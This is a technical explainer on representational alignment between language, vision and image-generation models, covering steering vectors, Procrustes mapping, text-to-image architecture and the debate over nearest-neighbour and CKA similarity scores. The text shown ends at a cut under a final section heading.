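# Shared representations across AI models: mapping activations between language models, and whether it works for image generators

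## How models hold information as vectors, and how an image generator is built

Representational alignment is how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs. Two language models from different companies start from different random numbers, learn from different text and often differ in size. But inputs that lie close together inside one model often lie close together inside the other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this similarity grows as models become more capable, and that it also exists between text models and image models.

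Because of this similarity, a researcher who has found the vector, or list of numbers, that makes one model more honest might translate it for a second model instead of starting again. The same idea applies to text-to-image generators, which make pictures from written prompts. In recent generators, the part that processes the prompt is a language model or close to one, so carrying a vector into it is much like carrying one between two language models. Whether anything can be carried into the part that makes the picture is a separate question with its own evidence.

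### Activations and embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, each activation has 5,376 numbers, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call activations opaque to human readers. A person can't tell what the text was about by looking at the numbers.

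An embedding is a vector that represents a whole input. The simplest way to get one is to average the activations over all the tokens, which gives a single vector for "a dog on a beach" regardless of how many tokens it has. That vector should be closer to the embedding of "a puppy by the sea" than to that of "quarterly tax return". Researchers often measure this closeness with the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) or the cosine, which is the inner product after both vectors are scaled to length one. The table of these values for all pairs of inputs is the model's kernel.

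### Feature directions and sparse autoencoders

Much of this research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly it represents the concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. The inputs whose activations extended furthest along it almost all mentioned the bridge, and weaker cases included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A model can have more of these directions than its activations have dimensions, because a space of several thousand dimensions can hold far more than several thousand directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

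To find the directions, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. For an activation x it first computes a strength for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features drop out. The network then rebuilds the activation from what remains:

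x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes the network to use few of them. For a sentence about fog over the Golden Gate Bridge, the strengths might be 6 for "Golden Gate Bridge", 2 for "fog" and 1 for "San Francisco". The largest autoencoder in the study had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rebuilt activations missed up to 35% of the variance in the originals.

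Single neurons, like learned directions, are candidates for readable units. Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a new case for them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, though they too note that most current tools work with features or directions.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change what it does. A feature direction can serve as one: when Anthropic turned up the bridge feature, Claude's answers began to dwell on the bridge. The commoner recipe needs no autoencoder. Take a set P of prompts that show some behaviour and a set N that show its opposite, record the activation h(x) for each prompt at one chosen layer, and subtract the averages:

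v = (average of h(x) over P) − (average of h(x) over N)

During a later run, each activation h becomes h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues did this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user proposes. Each of their pairs used the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activations at that letter, averaged the differences over all pairs, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. In one test, the user suggested eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 called this a great idea when the vector was added and declined to recommend the diet when it was subtracted.

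The choice of prompts strongly affects the vector. An earlier method, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate", so the vector also reflected incidental features of those words. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of that noise, but not a difference that runs through the whole set. If every polite prompt is also longer than its rude partner, the "politeness" vector will partly be a length vector. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the common causes of this problem. The strength of the vector matters too, since Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality fall at large multipliers.

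### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose model A represents each of four words with two numbers. The first number increases with age, and the second separates cats from dogs. Model B arranges the same words in the same pattern, but rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so a point (x, y) in A is at (−y, x) in B.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| kitten | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| cat | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) |
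| puppy | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| dog | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

The similarities are the same in both models. The inner product of "kitten" and "cat" is 1×3 + 3×3 = 12 in model A and (−3)×(−3) + 1×3 = 12 in model B, and the other pairs also match.

The steering vector for "grown-up" in model A is the average of "cat" and "dog", (3, 2), minus the average of "kitten" and "puppy", (1, 2), which gives (2, 0). Adding it to "kitten" in model A gives (3, 3), which is "cat". In model B, "kitten" is (−3, 1), and adding the same vector gives (−1, 1), which is "puppy", so the vector changes the species there instead of the age.

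A map from A to B fixes this. With "kitten", "cat" and "puppy" as anchor inputs, we look for the rotation R that brings their positions in A as close as possible to their positions in B, measured by the sum of squared distances. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. We multiply each position in B (as a column) by the matching position in A (as a row) and add the three resulting matrices to get M. Singular value decomposition then splits M into UΣVᵀ, and R = UVᵀ. Here M has rows (−13, −19) and (11, 13), and R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the quarter turn. R maps "dog", which was not used in the fit, to (−1, 3), exactly its position in model B. R also maps the steering vector to (0, 2), and adding (0, 2) to "kitten" in model B gives "cat".

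In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network, with a middle layer two numbers wide, several times on images of handwritten digits. The images' coordinates in that layer differed from run to run, but the distances between images were nearly the same.

For large models trained on different data, a pure rotation may be too rigid. Their activations may also have different numbers of entries, which makes it impossible to copy a vector directly from one model to the other. The next simplest choice is an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. The constant matters for activations but cancels out of a steering vector, which is a difference between two activations. An unconstrained matrix between two models of Gemma's width has about 29 million entries, and determining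 them all takes at least 5,376 anchor inputs. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which penalizes large entries to select one matrix among the many that fit.

### Three claims

In the toy example three things hold at once. With real models they can come apart:

1. The same inputs are similar in both models.
2. A simple map turns one model's activations into the other's.
3. A mapped vector has the same effect on behaviour in the target model as it had in the source model.

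Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one is not yet evidence for the next.

If two models' kernels match exactly, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) always maps one set of activations onto the other. Real kernels match only partly, and some of the scores used to compare them measure only whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. If one region of model B's activation space were stretched and another squeezed, most nearest neighbours would stay the same, but a single matrix could no longer map all of one model's activations onto the other's.

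A map can fit well and still fail to reproduce the same behaviour for other reasons. Fitting minimises the average error over the anchors, so whatever varies most among them dominates the result. Activations may hardly vary along the direction for refusing dangerous requests across a thousand holiday captions, so a map fitted on those captions could score well and still distort that direction. Even if the direction is mapped correctly, the target model's later layers also have to respond to it. Even within a single model, Templeton and colleagues test separately whether a concept is present when a feature is active and whether changing the feature changes the output.

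Model stitching is an intermediate test. As Huh and colleagues describe it, an experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a learned affine layer, and measures how well the joined network performs. This is a stricter test of the map than fitting error, because the second network has to work with the mapped activations. But it tests activations as a whole, so it may miss whether the map preserves the one direction a researcher wants to transfer. To support the claim about behaviour, researchers have to run the target model with the mapped vector added. The natural comparison is with a native vector, computed in the target model itself. Random vectors of equal length are a useful control, which *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses for ordinary steering. A mapped vector can pass this test even when the map is poor for other directions,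 because steering needs the map to preserve only one.

### From prompt to picture

A modern text-to-image generator has three main parts: a text encoder, a denoiser and an image compressor. In Qwen-Image, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, the denoiser has 20 billion parameters, the text encoder has 7 billion, and the compressor has far fewer.

Given the prompt "a red fox asleep on a snowy roof", Qwen-Image first wraps it in a fixed instruction to describe the image's colours, quantities, shapes, textures and spatial relationships, as the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains. The text encoder, a model called Qwen2.5-VL that accepts both text and images, then processes the instruction and prompt together. The generator takes the activations of the encoder's last layer, one vector per token, without having it write a reply. These vectors are the only information about the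 prompt that the denoiser receives.

The denoiser works on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, rather than on pixels. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million colour values. The compressor (a variational autoencoder) shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers per cell, or about 262,000 in all. The successor model shrinks each side by a factor of sixteen but keeps 64 numbers per cell, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), so the total is the same but the denoiser has a quarter as many positions to process.

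For the fox, the denoiser starts from a latent of pure random noise. What it does next follows from its training, which *Z-Image* (2025) sets out for another generator from Alibaba. The trainers take the latent of a real picture, x₁, and some random noise, x₀, and mix them in proportion t:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded caption, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from noise to picture. To generate a picture, the software starts at t = 0 and takes small steps in the predicted direction until t reaches 1. The base version of Z-Image takes 50 steps and the faster Turbo version takes 8, according to *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026). The second half of the compressor then expands the finished latent into the pixels of the fox picture.

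Language models have become a common choice for the encoder. Flux.1, a generator from 2024, has two text encoders: CLIP, which was trained to match captions to images, and T5-XXL, an older kind of language model. Z-Image uses Qwen3-4B, an ordinary small language model, and Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator with the same Qwen2.5-VL encoder as Qwen-Image. The developers of Qwen-Image and Z-Image froze the encoder while they trained the denoiser, so the encoder still produces the original model's activations. Qwen2.5-VL's developers built it by attaching an image encoder to the text model Qwen 2.5 and training everything together, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

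### Where a vector could go in

Someone could add a vector at several points between the fox prompt and the finished image. In Qwen-Image-2.0, one of these points is a separate language model that rewrites short prompts into detailed ones before they reach the encoder. A vector added there can change the picture only by changing the wording of the rewritten prompt.

The next place to intervene is the text encoder, at any of its layers or at its output. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026) adds a vector to every token's activation at the last layer, just before the denoiser receives it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) steers Stable Diffusion, an older generator, with features from the second-to-last layer of its text encoder. Some generators have more than one text encoder, so the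 experimenter must choose which to steer. Flux.1 has CLIP and T5-XXL, and Poppi and colleagues steer only T5-XXL.

The denoiser has more places where a vector could be added. It has its own layers, with activations for both the words and the image patches, because Qwen-Image and Z-Image process the two together. A vector could be added at one layer or many, at one step or all of them, and across the whole image or only where the roof is. It could also be added directly to the latent between two steps.

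Fitting a map between two denoisers is awkward because their activations depend on the amount of noise and the position in the picture as well as on the prompt. Each anchor input therefore needs a prompt, a noisy latent and a value of t, not just a sentence. If the two generators have different compressors, the same picture also gives two different latents, though Z-Image and Flux.1 avoid this because Z-Image uses Flux's compressor. Putting a vector into the text encoder avoids all these problems, but a changed picture is then evidence about the encoder only, because the denoiser has received different text vectors, much as it would from a different prompt.

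## Measuring whether different models represent things alike

Researchers can check whether two models treat the same inputs as similar without fitting a map between them. They run one set of inputs through both models, compute each model's kernel, which is a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs, and compare the two tables. With 1,000 inputs each table has a million entries, so they need a score that summarizes the comparison in one number. Much of the disagreement about how alike models are comes from the choice of score.

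### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

A kernel is a table whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of a model's embeddings of inputs i and j. Huh and colleagues use photographs with captions to compare a vision model (a network that turns images into vectors) with a text-only language model, which can't take photographs as input. The vision model's kernel holds the similarities between the photographs, and the language model's kernel holds the similarities between their captions, so entry (i, j) concerns the same two items in both kernels.

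The mutual nearest-neighbour score takes one item at a time. Let A(i) be the k items most similar to item i in model A, and B(i) the k items most similar to it in model B. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all n items:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here are invented similarities for five captioned photographs. The vision model's values are above the diagonal and the language model's are below it.

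| | Fox in snow | Dog in snow | Dog on beach | Surfer | Skier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in snow | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Dog in snow | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Dog on beach | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Surfer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Skier | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

With k = 2, the fox's neighbours in the vision model are the dog in snow (0.8) and the skier (0.6), perhaps because all three pictures are mostly white. In the language model, its neighbours are the two dogs (0.7 and 0.5). The models share one of the two neighbours, so the fox's score is 0.5.

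| Item | Nearest two, vision model | Nearest two, language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in snow | dog in snow, skier | dog in snow, dog on beach | 0.5 |
| Dog in snow | fox, dog on beach | dog on beach, fox | 1 |
| Dog on beach | dog in snow, surfer | dog in snow, fox | 0.5 |
| Surfer | dog on beach, skier | skier, dog on beach | 1 |
| Skier | fox, dog in snow | surfer, dog in snow | 0.5 |

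The average is 0.7. It depends only on which neighbours are in each set, not on their order or how close they are.

### The two experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, using the neighbour score with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs from the Places-365 scene collection. They judged each model's capability by testing its embeddings on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the neighbour score within each group. The models that solved the most tasks were the most alike, and the weak ones varied much more.

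The mix of models may explain part of this. Forty-nine of the 78 were copies of one small design, ResNet-18, trained on a wide range of photographic and synthetic image sets. Another 17 were vision transformers, a newer design that includes much larger networks. If most of the strong models were transformers, their shared design would have made them more alike regardless of their ability.

The better-known experiment compared language models with vision models on 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, again with k = 10. The language models were BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA models of several sizes. The vision models were transformers trained to classify images, fill in hidden patches (MAE), learn from images without labels (DINOv2), or match images with captions (CLIP). None of them is a text-to-image generator, so the results are not evidence about denoisers.

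Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's activations over the caption's tokens, and for each vision model they took the activation of a special token that summarizes the image. They clipped extreme entries and scaled every vector to length one. Since nobody knew in advance which layers would match, they scored every layer of one model against every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

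The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, in a nearly linear relationship. Larger and better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP matched them most closely, as one would expect of a model trained on captions, but the match weakened after further training on image classification. Language models that matched DINOv2 more closely also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

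The scores were low. The highest was about 0.16 out of 1, so even the highest-scoring pair of models shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. The scores may have a ceiling because images and captions carry different information. For example, a caption can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and no photograph plainly shows "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a small test, Huh's team used a language model to shorten very detailed captions, and the scores fell as the captions lost detail.

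They settled on nearest neighbours after first trying another score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also counts how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That argument is reasonable, but because they switched scores after seeing a weak result, it matters what CKA measures and why the two scores differ.

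### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares the whole of both kernels. Each kernel is first centred, which means subtracting the average of entry (i, j)'s row and the average of its column, then adding back the average of the whole table. If K̄ and L̄ are the centred kernels, then

CKA = Σ K̄(i, j) L̄(i, j) / √(Σ K̄(i, j)² × Σ L̄(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each item paired with itself. This is much like a correlation coefficient between the two tables. For the five photographs it comes to 1.85 / √(2.08 × 2.13), or 0.88.

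Rotating one model's activations, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them unevenly lowers it. CKA therefore comes closer to testing whether a rotation could map one model's activations onto the other's. But its values are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would score.

### What unrelated models score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that neither score is zero for models with nothing in common.

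The neighbour-overlap score expected by chance is k/(n − 1). If model B's k neighbours of an item are drawn at random from the other n − 1 items, each of model A's k neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them. The expected overlap is therefore k²/(n − 1) items, and dividing by k gives the score. In the example with five photographs, the chance score is 2/4, or 0.5, so the observed 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance.

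For k = 10 and 1,024 items, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, which is roughly one shared neighbour for every ten items. If the items were independent, the score would typically differ from this by only about 0.001. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance level and can't be an accident, but 84% of the neighbours still differ.

CKA's chance level depends on the models' width, the number of values in each activation. For two unrelated models with d values per activation and the same variation in every direction, the true covariance between any value in one model and any value in the other is zero. An estimate from n inputs will still be about 1/√(n − 1) above or below zero. CKA's numerator adds up the squares of these d² errors, so they can't cancel, and the sum is about d²/(n − 1). Dividing by the denominator, which is about d, gives a chance level of roughly d/n as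 long as d is small compared with n.

In a space with many dimensions, a few random vectors are usually nearly at right angles to each other. Each kernel then has large values on the diagonal, where an item is compared with itself, and values near zero everywhere else, so two kernels look alike regardless of what the models have learned. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with n fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, even when the true similarity is much lower.

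Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all ways of shuffling the pairs:

chance level = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

P is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. To compute it, one adds up the diagonal of the centred kernel, squares the result and divides by the sum of all the kernel's squared entries. The five photographs give 2.68 for the vision model and 2.52 for the language model. The chance level is therefore 2.60/4, or 0.65, which makes the CKA of 0.88 less impressive than it looks.

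If activations vary equally in all d directions, the formula gives a chance level of about d/(n + d) for n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so their chance levels are lower, but anyone who compares wider and wider models on the same 1,024 captions can still expect CKA to rise even if the models grow no more alike. In Huh and colleagues' experiment, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

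### Taking the best of many layers

Depth adds a second source of inflation. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 layer pairs between them. Even if the models are unrelated and each pair's score merely fluctuates around the chance level, the highest of the 768 will be well above it. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the chance level, σ describes the size of the fluctuations, M is the number of layer pairs and C is a constant. This grows slowly, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the effective number of comparisons smaller. But deeper models are usually wider too, so the two effects push in the same direction. Both could produce a rising trend with model size.

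Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once by shuffling. They reassign the captions at random, so that each photograph gets some other photograph's caption, and apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model. Then they compute all the layer scores again and keep the highest, exactly as with the real pairs. After several hundred shuffles they know how high the best score tends to be when the pairing means nothing. They take roughly the 95th percentile as a threshold τ and convert the real score s into

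calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A perfect score of 1 stays 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. With a threshold of 0.02, a neighbour score of 0.16 would become 0.14, and with a threshold of 0.45, a CKA of 0.6 would become 0.27. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest score is not enough, because this still favours pairs that scored high by chance. In a test on random numbers, that procedure still gave deeper models higher scores, while the full method removed the effect.

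### What survived the correction

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, using 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gave 204 combinations. They computed how each score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
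| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit of the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |

After the correction, the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed, but the trends in the global scores shrank a great deal, to weak correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. The figures for the rotation come from a subset with DINOv2 as the only vision family. All 204 combinations still scored above chance at the 5% level, on both global and local scores, but the evidence that overall shape becomes more alike as language models improve largely disappeared.

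High correlations before calibration can be consistent with the very weak CKA trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a correlation measures how steadily a score rises, not how much it rises.

Gröger and colleagues also report that distances do not match across models, even locally. They used a version of CKA whose kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), counts only very close pairs when σ is small. At σ = 0.1, most combinations scored no better than chance. From this and the neighbour results, they conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how near. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

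The test at σ = 0.1 seems too weak to support the point about distances. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that nearest neighbours in this Wikipedia set have an average cosine similarity of 0.80 for DINOv2 and 0.50 for OpenLLaMA. For unit vectors, a cosine of 0.80 means a squared distance of 0.4, which gives a kernel value of about two billionths at σ = 0.1. Both tables are therefore practically zero off the diagonal, so there is almost nothing in them to compare.

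Shi and colleagues also object to the result on global shape. They argue that the threshold tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer that produced the best score. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.375. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.60, but another of its layers has a very high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.45. The larger model's calibrated score is then 0.27, so it ranks below the small model because of a layer that didn't produce its best score.

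On the first LLaMA family, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. The trend kept its sign when they calibrated CKA at a layer chosen in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. But their explanation doesn't obviously cover the fourth row of the table. CKA with a built-in correction should have a chance level of zero at every layer, yet it lost its trend completely in Gröger and colleagues' results.

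### Structure against distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer test of distances. It points out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a gap between the two scores could come from either difference.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all n items, directly or through other items. It always has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. They also made a version of each score that takes distance into account. It gives every shared neighbour or link the weight

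w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are the distances between the two items in models A and B, rescaled to be comparable. The parameter τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

Across the same 204 combinations of models, both scores that ignore distance generally rose with model size after calibration. Requiring distances to match lowered the local and global scores at almost the same rate:

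| Strictness | Local score retained | Global score retained |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is expected, since stricter weights can only lower a score. The more telling result is that the trend with model size flattened for both scores as τ shrank. You and colleagues conclude that the difference between structure and distance matters much more than the difference between local and global. They found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models.

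At face value, the local figures for τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 correspond to typical mismatches of 10 to 17% in the distances between shared neighbours. Most distances in spaces with thousands of dimensions are fairly similar, so a mismatch of that size may be a substantial fraction of the range of distances.

The claim about global structure is weaker than it looks. Each item's link to its nearest neighbour is part of the minimum spanning tree. If it were missing, adding it would close a loop containing a longer link from the same item, and removing that longer link would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The tree score is therefore mostly the neighbour score with k = 1, which would explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across You and colleagues' 204 combinations.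 Shi and colleagues also found more shared links of other kinds than chance would produce, but they did not establish a trend in those links with model size.

### Larger collections

All of these results depend on about a thousand items. In a set that small, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might have any other vehicle as its neighbour because the set contains no closer match.

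Koepke and colleagues measured the neighbour score on larger sets of items. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA at k = 10, it fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a larger set, the two models can have different but sensible neighbours for the same item. For a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

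If k grows with the collection, so that the neighbours are always the closest 1%, the score stays about the same. Better language models also still match vision models more closely, a trend that vanished on a million items with k fixed at 10. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison. They are surely right, and Koepke and colleagues also describe it as a change of scale. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so a finer scale alone does not make every pair diverge. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

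### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in 55 language models, including recent ones. It continued in part when they measured ability by text prediction or HellaSwag. When they used tests of knowledge and reasoning, recent models fell below the older models' trend line, and the scores levelled off. The old trend line predicted the new scores less accurately than simply using their average would have.

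The captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek on several sets of captions. It measured ability with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The correlation between ability and alignment was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of long, careful descriptions written by people. Length was not the main reason for the difference, because the correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length.

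With only 21 models, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could easily be chance. Still, the result shows that the trend can hold for newer models when the captions describe the pictures well. The trend also depends on which ability is measured. Alignment on DOCCI correlated at 0.73 with scores on ARC, a set of science questions, but did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that alignment is related to knowledge about the world, which both pictures and text reflect, rather than to general ability.

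Their comparison of different kinds of pairs helps to put a score like 0.16 in perspective:

| Pair | Neighbour score, k = 10 |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, best layers, Wikipedia | 0.143 |
| Vision and language models on COCO or DOCCI, best cases | above 0.3 |
| Two language models (Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2), Wikipedia | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models, best layers, Wikipedia | 0.538 |

With good captions, separately trained vision and language models can score higher on similarity than the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained to match. They still score well below two models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues found a similar gap with captions of up to 500 words. Adding detail raised the scores until the captions reached somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

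For carrying vectors between language models, the relevant figures are those comparing models of the same kind, and they are much more encouraging than 0.16. Koepke and colleagues also compared how six language models rank the distances between descriptions of images from one category, such as one breed of dog. The rank correlations between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98, so the models agree closely on fine detail, in the order of distances as well as in which descriptions are neighbours.

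Similarity scores also depend on which layers are compared. Herbst and colleagues found that vision and language models match best in their later layers but never at the last one, where the match can be far weaker than at the best layer. Qwen-Image takes its prompt vectors from the last layer of its text encoder, so a score from a language model's best layer may overstate the similarity of the vectors that reach the denoiser.

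### Similarity and behaviour

Two models can have a perfect similarity score at a layer and behave very differently. If someone copies a language model and retrains only the layers after the twentieth, the original and the copy will have identical activations at layer 20, so every score described here would be 1. But the copy might refuse requests that the original answers.

CKA can also fall when a model's output stays the same. If one model's activations become ten times larger along some direction, and its next layer divides that direction by ten, its output doesn't change, but the distances between its activations do, so CKA falls. Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Under idealized training, two runs from different random starting points almost always end with a CKA below 1, although both solve the task equally well.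 More data doesn't help, but weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, does, because it penalizes one of the equivalent solutions less than the rest.

A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that a single direction will transfer between models. Herbst and colleagues compressed the activations before comparing them and found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the match between vision and language models. The language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, so most of them have little influence on the score, and a direction for honesty or for refusing requests could lie mostly among them.

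Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, measured both similarity and behaviour. A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, given an action, and a planner can use it to choose actions. Li and colleagues trained several world models with the same design but different vision models as their input, and compared each with a reference model built on the smallest DINOv2. The world models built on larger versions of DINOv2 had the most similar neighbours to the reference, but they reached the goal in only 72 to 74% of trials in a maze task. The reference reached it in every trial, as did a world model built on SigLIP, another vision model, which was less similar to the reference.

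Li and colleagues therefore tested function separately. They stitched pairs of world models together with a small trained adapter and used the combined model for planning. For several pairs of good models, the success rate fell only a little.

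## Why separately trained models might agree

An explanation of why models agree would also indicate what kind of map can carry a vector from one to another. Some arguments imply that the map is a rotation, and others only that it is a general matrix. A few imply only that the models place the same items near each other, in which case a simple map may not exist.

### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why better models should become more alike. One is that fewer representations work when a model has to do more tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on ear shape, fur or the typical background, but fewer ways of representing the picture would also let it estimate the animal's age and describe the scene. Predicting the next word of web text amounts to a great many tasks, so few representations should work for large language models.

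The argument assumes that the models share most of their tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common. The argument also infers internal similarity from the constraints that tasks place on outputs. Many internal arrangements can produce the same output, so shared tasks can rule out some arrangements without leaving only one.

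Greater capacity is another reason models might agree. If an objective has one best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks end up with different approximations. Consistent with this, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) found that wider networks had more similar representations on artificial data. But the argument holds only if a single best representation exists and models with different objectives share it. A larger network can also express more of the alternatives that fit the data equally well.

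Huh and colleagues address those alternatives with the remaining pressure, a preference for simple solutions. Training tends to produce simple fits, partly because of penalties such as weight decay, and they suggest that this tendency grows with model size. But this preference would lead two models to agree only if the same functions were simple for both, and different functions may be easy to express in networks of different designs.

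Separately trained models may also be alike because their developers make similar choices, a possibility that Huh and colleagues list among the limitations of their argument. Researchers copy successful designs, often aim for human-like behaviour, and prefer whatever runs well on the available chips.

### From co-occurrence to a common kernel

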